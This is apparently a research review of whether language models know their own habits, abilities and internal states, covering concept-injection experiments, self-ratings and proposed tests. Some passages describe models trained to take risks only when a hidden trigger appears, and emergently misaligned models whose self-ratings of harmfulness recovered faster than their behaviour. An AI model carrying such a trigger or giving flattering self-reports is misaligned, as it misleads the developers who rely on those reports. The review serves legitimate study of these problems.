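Some questions were less demanding than others. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" has only two answers, and one question in the word game, about how the model felt on hearing the secret word, included the word itself. As a partial control, Bozoukov and colleagues applied the vector for one habit and asked about another. Risk vectors produced matching answers about code only 18% to 22% of the time, and code vectors produced matching answers about risk 10% or 11% of the time. Each habit seems to have its own direction, which doesn't suggest that the model has a general ability to know its habits.

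In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to make risky or safe choices, then examined what the adapter added to its activations. It added almost the same direction everywhere, even when the model read a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they translated the direction for safe choices into tokens, the top ten included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". They hypothesize that the model already had a general concept of risk or caution, and that the adapter learned to activate it.

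Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, thinks this suggests an introspective mechanism like the one in his concept-injection experiments, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also suggests a connection. This inference is doubtful, because an active "risk" direction could produce both the gambles and the description without the model inspecting itself, like the stimulus that makes a model say "love". An experimenter could test whether the model attributes the habit to itself by asking it how risk-seeking its users are. If it calls them risk-seeking too, the vector has influenced all its answers.

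Wang and colleagues also found a case where self-report failed. They trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples but were worse than the untrained model at reporting that they had such a trigger. Conditional habits may be harder to report than constant ones, though Betley and colleagues had more success with the same task.

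In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained models that could describe how much weight they gave each feature of a choice, which is more detailed than describing a tendency. The researchers generated the weights at random, used the models' choices to estimate the weights they had actually learned, and compared the models' reports with those estimates. A learning agent's reports should be checked against what it learned, because training doesn't always instil exactly what the trainer intended. Random weights also make it less likely that a single concept like "risk" explains the reports.

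### Reports that recover before behaviour does

In most of these experiments, researchers ask the model about a habit once, after training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked before and after two rounds of training. They first trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such training is known to make models more harmful in general. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. They measured how harmful the models' answers were and how harmful the models rated themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1.

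| | Original models | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rating | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rating | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings moved in the right direction both times, and across all 15 models they correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about its own safety can be informative. But after the corrective training, the trivia models rated themselves nearly as harmless as before, while their answers remained much more harmful, mainly in the two smaller model sizes. The scales aren't directly comparable, since the harmfulness score used only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair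 more complete than it was. Unlike the estimate in the first example, which was slow to reflect changes in the agent, these self-ratings improved more than the models' behavior did.

Training a model directly on its own record has limits too. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The predictions came to follow the models' real accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects they followed only how strongly a model favoured one answer over the others. The models learned this signal early and could use it widely, but it can't reveal an error that a model makes consistently. So an agent trained on a record of its geography answers may learn little about which of its confident chemistry answers are wrong.

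### Models that underrate themselves

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports some quick experiments on how well leading models know their own identity and abilities. Variengien removed the hidden instructions that usually tell models who they are, then asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. They correctly identified their family, but not their version or tier, such as Haiku or Opus. They also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 predicted similar scores for themselves on an index of general capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

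The models did little better when Variengien gave them free access to the web and let them write code to test themselves. They barely changed their estimates, and most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date. This reasoning is sound, but it uses no evidence about how well the model performs.

Variengien suggests that a model's self-model comes more from text about earlier AI systems than from its own behaviour, even after millions of practice episodes on very hard tasks. If he is right, a model's self-estimate is out of date in much the same way as the estimate with the ten-point lag, except that its lag depends on the age of its training text.

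Several findings are consistent with the idea that models' self-descriptions come from what they have read about AI. Two models of very different ability gave similar estimates, as they would if both had read the same descriptions. The models that Bai and colleagues tested attributed nearly every text to GPT or Claude, the families that people write about most. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' answers about themselves predicted their habits no better than their answers about AI agents in general. *The Artificial Self* makes the compatible point that systems trained largely on human text don't inherently know how to make sense of their own situation.

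A model's ignorance of its own version number is weaker evidence. Its training text can hardly describe a release that doesn't exist yet, so whichever theory is right, the model would have to learn its version from its developer.

Other findings suggest that training text is not the whole explanation. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested in 2025 *over*estimated their success on programming tasks, although their training text presumably described weaker systems. Models may judge single tasks differently from overall ability, or they may pick up their confidence on tasks from human writers. The models trained by Betley and colleagues described habits they had learned only from examples, and when Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself partly changed to match. Training on behaviour can evidently change how a model describes itself. It may do so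 easily for a simple trait with a name, but poorly for the model's estimate of its current ability.

The suggestion also doesn't explain why the models learned so little from testing themselves. Old text could explain a low starting estimate, but a good reasoner would raise it after passing a hard test. Maybe the models chose uninformative tests, or couldn't convert the results into a score on the index. Developers may also have trained them to be modest.

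A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. A developer could train one copy of a model on added text that describes similar AI systems as strong, and another on added text that describes them as weak, while checking that the copies' actual abilities stay equal. The developer could then train two more copies on identical text but give one of them more practice. If Variengien is right, the text should change the models' estimates of their own abilities, and the practice should hardly affect them. His comparison of Fable and Haiku resembles the second half of this experiment, but the two models may differ in much besides practice.

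### Conditions for a learning agent

Learning adds three conditions to those for a single accurate self-report, and an experimenter can test each of them:

1. *Timely updating.* Change the agent's competence by a known amount, and count how many batches pass before its reports match. The acceptable delay depends on how fast the agent normally changes.
2. *Evidence from its own record.* Give two copies the same public information but different histories of success, and see whether their self-estimates differ accordingly. The record also has to cover the kind of task in question.
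3. *Doubt about its own reliability.* Show the agent that its confident answers have often been wrong, and see whether it lowers its confidence in similar answers.

The doubt has to be there before the evidence arrives. Suppose an agent gives a 5% probability to the possibility that its "90%" answers are really right only 60% of the time. It then finds that 12 of the last 20 were right. That result is about 505 times as likely if the true rate is 60%:

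$$\frac{0.6^{12}\times0.4^{8}}{0.9^{12}\times0.1^{8}}\approx505,\qquad \frac{0.05}{0.95}\times505\approx26.6$$

The agent should now be about 96% sure that it has been overconfident, and should say about 61% where it used to say 90%. An agent that had assigned zero probability to being overconfident would still say 90%.

Dawid's theorem still applies after the agent adds such doubts. If the agent remains coherent, it will be certain that its *corrected* forecasts are calibrated. Something other than those forecasts has to keep comparing them with the results and be able to overrule them. That could be a person, or a part of the agent that doesn't rely on the agent's theory of itself.

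## Whether language models detect their own internal states

A model may call itself risk-seeking without having examined its internal states. Concept injection is a stricter test of whether a model can detect those states, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed inside the model and the conversation contains no clues about the change. A reliable report of the change must therefore depend on the model's activations.

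A model's report may still depend on its internal states in an uninteresting way. Injecting a concept might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question (*yes-bias*). The model might detect that its state is unusual but not how (*anomaly detection*). Or it might form a second-order state, such as a representation of "a thought about bread", and report that. Combined with a tendency to talk about bread, any of these could produce the reply "I notice an injected thought about bread".

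### Injected thoughts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the experiment that started this line of work. Lindsey ran it on nine Claude models:

1. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked what it detected on this trial.
2. On injection trials, he added the vector for one of 50 randomly selected words at a single layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the reply. On control trials he added nothing.
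3. Another model graded the reply. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected an injected thought and name the right concept, and it had to report the detection before it had started talking about the concept.

The last requirement rules out a model that diagnoses itself from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The 20% figure is therefore closer to a maximum than an average. They did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The production models never claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, which is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

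Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms. So did models with no assistant training, and none of those had a detection rate above their false-alarm rate. The production models therefore avoid false alarms partly because training makes them deny such things by default. Firmly denying them by default makes each "yes" more informative, but it can also hide weaker signals.

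Lindsey checked several ways the result might be an artefact. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "no" did not make it say "yes" more often. To test whether Claude might claim a detection just to get a chance to talk about the word, he told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

He also tried injecting the *opposite* of a concept's vector, which has no obvious meaning. Claude reported these injections about as well as ordinary ones, and named words such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. In another test, he dropped the explanation of the experiment and asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Claude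 sometimes seems able to register that something is odd without being able to tell what it is.

### Telling thoughts from text

The vectors come from activations that text produced, so injecting the vector for "bread" might make a model respond as if the word were in its input. To test this, Lindsey showed the models a sentence and injected the vector for an unrelated word over the sentence's tokens. He then asked them either to repeat the sentence or to say what word they were thinking about. All the models did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse.

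A bias toward answering "yes" can't explain this result, since neither answer is "yes". But a model asked what word it is thinking about could take the shortcut in Lindsey's "love" example, where a tendency to say the word is enough to answer correctly. Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising, because the later layers of a network are known to hold more abstract information than the words of the prompt.

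### Disowned words

Lindsey next looked for a case where a model might introspect without being asked to. He asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, for example "bread". When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

Adding the "bread" vector to Claude's activations from before the planted word changed the result. Claude called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector later, during the question about the accident, had no similar effect. Claude could still transcribe the sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten it. The effect was strongest at a layer only slightly over halfway through the model, so this probably isn't the mechanism that detects injected thoughts.

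Anomaly detection explains this result badly, because the injection adds something unusual to Claude's state yet makes Claude less likely to object to the planted word. Lindsey suggests that Claude consults an earlier record of what it intended to say. A less demanding explanation is that Claude checks whether the word fits the preceding text. The injected vector makes that text seem partly about bread, so "bread" seems like a natural reply. Anyone could make the same check on a stranger's conversation. An experimenter could test between these explanations by attributing the planted word to another speaker and asking Claude whether that speaker meant to say it. If the injection makes Claude equally willing to accept the other speaker's "bread", the check isn't about Claude's own intentions.

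### Thinking about aquariums on request

In the last set of experiments, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was stronger when he told them to think about the word than when he told them not to, but both were above the level for words he hadn't mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked much like a direct instruction. The basic result held for every model, weak or strong.

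This shows that a model can control an internal state, but it could do so without detecting that state. The instruction names the word, and these models routinely follow instructions about a topic. Lindsey accepts that introspective awareness may not be involved.

### A signal that disappears near the output

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject anything into Claude, so they have turned to models whose weights are public. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and changed the procedure. They injected a concept only while the model processed a first exchange, which they had written in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether they had injected anything. The model could detect the injection only from the activations it had kept from the earlier tokens.

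When researchers asked the model whether it detected an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An experimenter who only read the replies would have concluded that the model detected nothing. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

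They also looked at what the model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. From about layer 48 of 64, the activations began to favour "yes" after an injection. The probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. So the network held information about the injection that its answer did not convey. By the definition used here, holding that information does not yet amount to self-knowledge in the model's report.

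The table shows the model's accuracy under some of the 24 prompts. Accuracy is the average of the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.

| What the prompt said the researchers had done | Added document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the activations (true) | None | 50.1% |
| Changed the activations (true) | Case for introspection | 69.6% |
| Retrained the weights (false) | Case for introspection | 84% |
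| Made a concept "more salient" (vague) | None | 68% |
| Made a concept "more salient" (vague) | Meaningless filler text | 84% |

The third row is hard to reconcile with detailed self-knowledge. A model that could tell what had happened to it should have done worse when the prompt described something else. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model can't determine the precise nature of the intervention. Results differed between two larger models. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen reached 88.6% accuracy with a document containing the true description and the case for introspection. With the same document, Llama 3.3 70B fell to 37.9%, from 75.2% with no document. An accuracy below 50% means that Llama said "yes" less often when there was something to detect than when there wasn't.

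The 32-billion-parameter model did carry some information about which concept had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and had the model choose from a numbered list, again reading the answer from the intermediate layers. Perfect identification would have conveyed 3.17 bits. The choices conveyed 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with a document making the case for introspection, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to six and to between four and five, respectively. Under the best prompt, the choices conveyed 1.66 bits, and the model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

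### How much a yes-bias could explain

*Introspection or entropy?* replicates the experiment in open models and reports that injection disturbs the whole distribution of a model's answers. Injection raises the score for "yes" even on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", so a "yes" to the injection question isn't by itself evidence of detection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their factual control questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. But the two findings can both be true. Raising the score for "yes" by a fixed amount multiplies the *odds* of "yes" by a fixed factor, and the effect on the probability depends on where it started. In the Qwen experiment, going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds by about 82:

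$$\frac{0.399/0.601}{0.008/0.992}\approx 82$$

A bias that raises the probability of saying that the Earth is flat from 0.001% to 0.08% would raise a probability of 50% to nearly 99%. A question with such a low starting probability looks unaffected even if the bias is very large.

Questions with no settled answer are therefore a much better control. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included six, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and the rate of "yes" answers to these moved by at most 8 points. This is good evidence against a uniform yes-bias in this model, although an average of 50% can hide questions that the model already answered almost always "yes" or almost always "no". Injecting random noise of the same size instead of the concept vector also had almost no effect. When the prompt included a poetic text about attention, the model said "yes" 47% of the time *without* an injection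 and less often with one. A yes-bias can't explain that drop, but the drop would also be strange if the model were detecting injections.

Injection still shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?" (they don't), by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than answers to the injection question did. Injection seems to unsettle answers that the model was already unsure of.

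The same arithmetic weakens Lindsey's control. He asked Claude unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and it still answered "no". How much this shows depends on how strongly Claude favored "no" on each question to begin with, which we can't tell from a sample of replies.

### Noticing something and guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, argue that detection is *content-agnostic*. The models they studied could detect that something had happened to them but couldn't reliably identify which concept was involved, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In Lindsey's data, "apple" was also one of the two words that a refusal-free version of Claude Opus 4 named most often when he had injected nothing, so it seems to be a default guess when a model has no evidence about the concept.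 *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and also found only partial introspection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as its trained assistant character, which is consistent with the poor results Lindsey found in models without that training. The paper traces detection to a two-stage circuit. In the layers just after the injection, some internal features respond to changes in many different directions. These features suppress later ones that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers.

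The circuit helps to explain why a model can correctly report that something happened but misidentify what it was. Many different changes can trigger the circuit, which also explains why detection is more than particular vectors pushing the model towards "yes". The circuit is more like a simple detector than an observer, but if it responds to a change in the model's own activations, its output is grounded in that change, as a battery gauge's reading is grounded in the battery's charge.

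Developers can also directly train models to detect their own internal states, as Rivera and Africa (2026) did in *Steering Awareness*. This shows that the network contains the information needed to report those states. It is poor evidence that ordinary models use that information, because the training may have created the ability to detect them.

### Altered activations or altered prompts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the answer can't be inferred from the model's input alone. (Song and colleagues require more, since they also compare how much computation an outsider would need.) The second is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a representation *about* the model's task-related states, such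 as "my answer was a guess".

Concept injection meets the condition on access because the text is the same whether or not the experimenter injects anything. The dispute is over second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some overall size. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without representing any state as a state. They compare the distinction to one in computing, where every program uses the values in its memory but only some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

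In Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. To distinguish the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition that changed only the prompt, using lines such as "You are obsessed with olives. Everything you want to say somehow relates to olives." They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, using 32 concepts and two wordings of the instructions. For each model, they searched for layers and strengths at which detection worked.

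With only two possible answers, injection or nothing, Llama 70B and Gemma distinguished injections from untouched trials better than chance. Llama 70B also called many of the altered prompts injections. With "altered prompt" as a third possible answer, no model separated the two reliably:

- Llama 70B was near chance and favoured "injection". With the other wording, it divided real injections about equally between "injection" and "altered prompt".
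- Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.
- Qwen 72B, which had not detected injections in the simpler test either, almost always gave the same answer.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports follow a general sense of irregularity, and that none of the evidence shows the models monitoring their own activations. The results from the tests with only two allowed answers fit that conclusion well, but a model that sees an obviously manipulated prompt and can only say "injection" or "nothing" has no right answer.

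The test with three answers has a different weakness. The alteration to a prompt is in plain English, so a model could recognise it just by reading, without any introspection. A model that fails this part may have misunderstood the task or just preferred one of the options, which Singh and colleagues accept was sometimes the case. I don't think the failure is much evidence about access to activations in particular. It does show that we can't take these models' talk of "injected thoughts" at face value, because they also apply the phrase to sentences in the prompt.

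Passing a behavioural test wouldn't settle whether a model detects its own internal states either. Singh and colleagues hold that behaviour alone can't establish second-order computation. Establishing it would take evidence from inside the network, such as an intervention that disrupts the model's reports without changing the behaviour they describe.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

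A different kind of experiment borrows from biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate or brain activity and learn to control it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave language models something similar:

1. They recorded a model's activations as it read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried".
2. They chose a direction in the space of activations, measured how far each sentence's activations lay along it, and divided the sentences into two groups.
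3. In a new prompt, they showed the model some of the sentences with their group labels and asked it to label others.

Ji-An and colleagues chose the direction in the models' activations in two ways. They trained a classifier to separate morally wrong actions from acceptable ones, and they also found the directions along which the activations varied most. The models labelled new sentences with accuracy well above chance, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could monitor their own activations.

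But a model that works out that the labels roughly mean "wrong" and "acceptable" can do the task by judging the sentences. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier. The resulting direction was still a property of the model's activations, but it no longer corresponded to anything in the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. For the directions along which activations vary most, they trained a simple classifier on activations from the model's lowest layer, which encode little more than which words the sentence contains. This classifier matched or beat the models' own predictions.

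Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) found much the same when they gave models prompts containing a false statement (the capital of France is Rome) that contradicted their stored knowledge (it is Paris). The model had to predict how strongly each answer appeared in its own layers, on a three-grade scale. Gemma 3 27B chose the right grade for its stored answer 48% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the names "France" and "Rome", with no information about the conflict, was right 57% of the time. For Llama 3 70B, the model scored 46% and the classifier 50%.

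These comparisons defeat the claim of privileged access, since an outsider with less information did as well or better, but they don't prove that the models lack access. The network might not use a direction derived from shuffled labels, and if it doesn't, it would be unreasonable to expect the model to report it.

A better design needs labels that are relevant to the model but that nobody could work out from the sentence alone. Activations depend on both the sentence and the weights, so the labels would have to reflect something specific to how this model processes the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (September 2026) is a feedback study designed around privileged access.

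Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could shift their activations along a direction when asked to. As with the aquariums, the models may only be controlling what they write about. If a model has inferred that one label goes with wrongdoing, it can shift its activations by writing about wrongdoing.

### Which explanation fits which result

The table leaves out the feedback labels and control on request, since a model can succeed at both without detecting anything about itself.

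| Result | Yes-bias | Anomaly detection | Second-order state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reports and names an injected word on 20% of trials | Partly, if an urge to say the word supplies the name | Explains the report but not the name | Well, but not why it usually fails |
| Claude names an injected word and still repeats the sentence | Poorly | Poorly | Well, but so does an urge to say the word |
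| Claude accepts a planted word after an earlier injection | Poorly | Poorly | Well, but so does a check against the context |
| Qwen detects 39.9% of injections with few false alarms | Poorly | Well | Well |
| Qwen does no worse with a false account of the intervention | Neutral | Well | Poorly |
| Models guess "apple" | Well | Well | Poorly |
| Open models confuse altered prompts with injections | Partly | Well | Poorly |
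| Injection favours "yes" on unrelated questions | Well | Poorly | Poorly |

Anomaly detection does best overall, but the table leaves out a problem with it. Models detect random vectors less often than the vector for "bread", even though random vectors are surely at least as unusual. Lindsey had to inject random vectors at four times the usual strength before Claude detected any, and even then it reported only 9 in 100. In Qwen they had almost no effect. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that later layers ignore most random changes, so a change counts as an anomaly only if it alters what the network goes on to compute. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis more complicated than "the model notices when something is off".

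I think a mixture of three mechanisms most likely explains the results. A general anomaly signal responds to the disturbance, the injected concept makes the model more likely to name that concept, and an ordinary consistency check accounts for how the model responds to planted words. Each mechanism depends on the model's activations, so the reports can amount to coarse self-knowledge. None requires the model to represent a thought as its own. Such a second-order state could still explain Claude's successes, but the results so far don't require one, and open models have mostly been wrong when researchers asked for details that such a state should supply.

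Shiller (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *LLM Introspection*, a review for Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems. He reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. He also examined the relationship between accurate reports and a model's tendency to deny having mental states. This tendency matters because a model that always denies having them will have few false alarms but also few detections. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that other factors can account for much of the appearance of introspection.

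Shiller thinks the question is still open. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models whose internals only their developers can inspect. He argues that researchers with this access now have to show that their models are different, since similar behaviour in open models has other explanations. This seems fair. The best evidence for introspection comes from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the strongest evidence against it comes from open models, so each side can say that the other tested the wrong system.

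Some of the missing tests would be cheap for anyone with access to Claude:

1. Ask whether the experimenter left this trial *alone*. A model that detects the injection now has to answer "no", while a yes-bias still favours "yes".
2. Inject during one of two sentences and ask which. Neither answer is "yes", and the model has to know more than that something happened.
3. For controls, use unrelated questions that get a "yes" about as often as the injection question does, and compare the change in odds.
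4. Replace the blunt prompts about olives with passages that bring olives to mind without naming them, so that the model can't find the answer just by reading.
5. Disable the detection circuit and inject "bread" again. If Claude still drifts into talking about bread but no longer reports a thought about it, the report depends on something separate from the thought.
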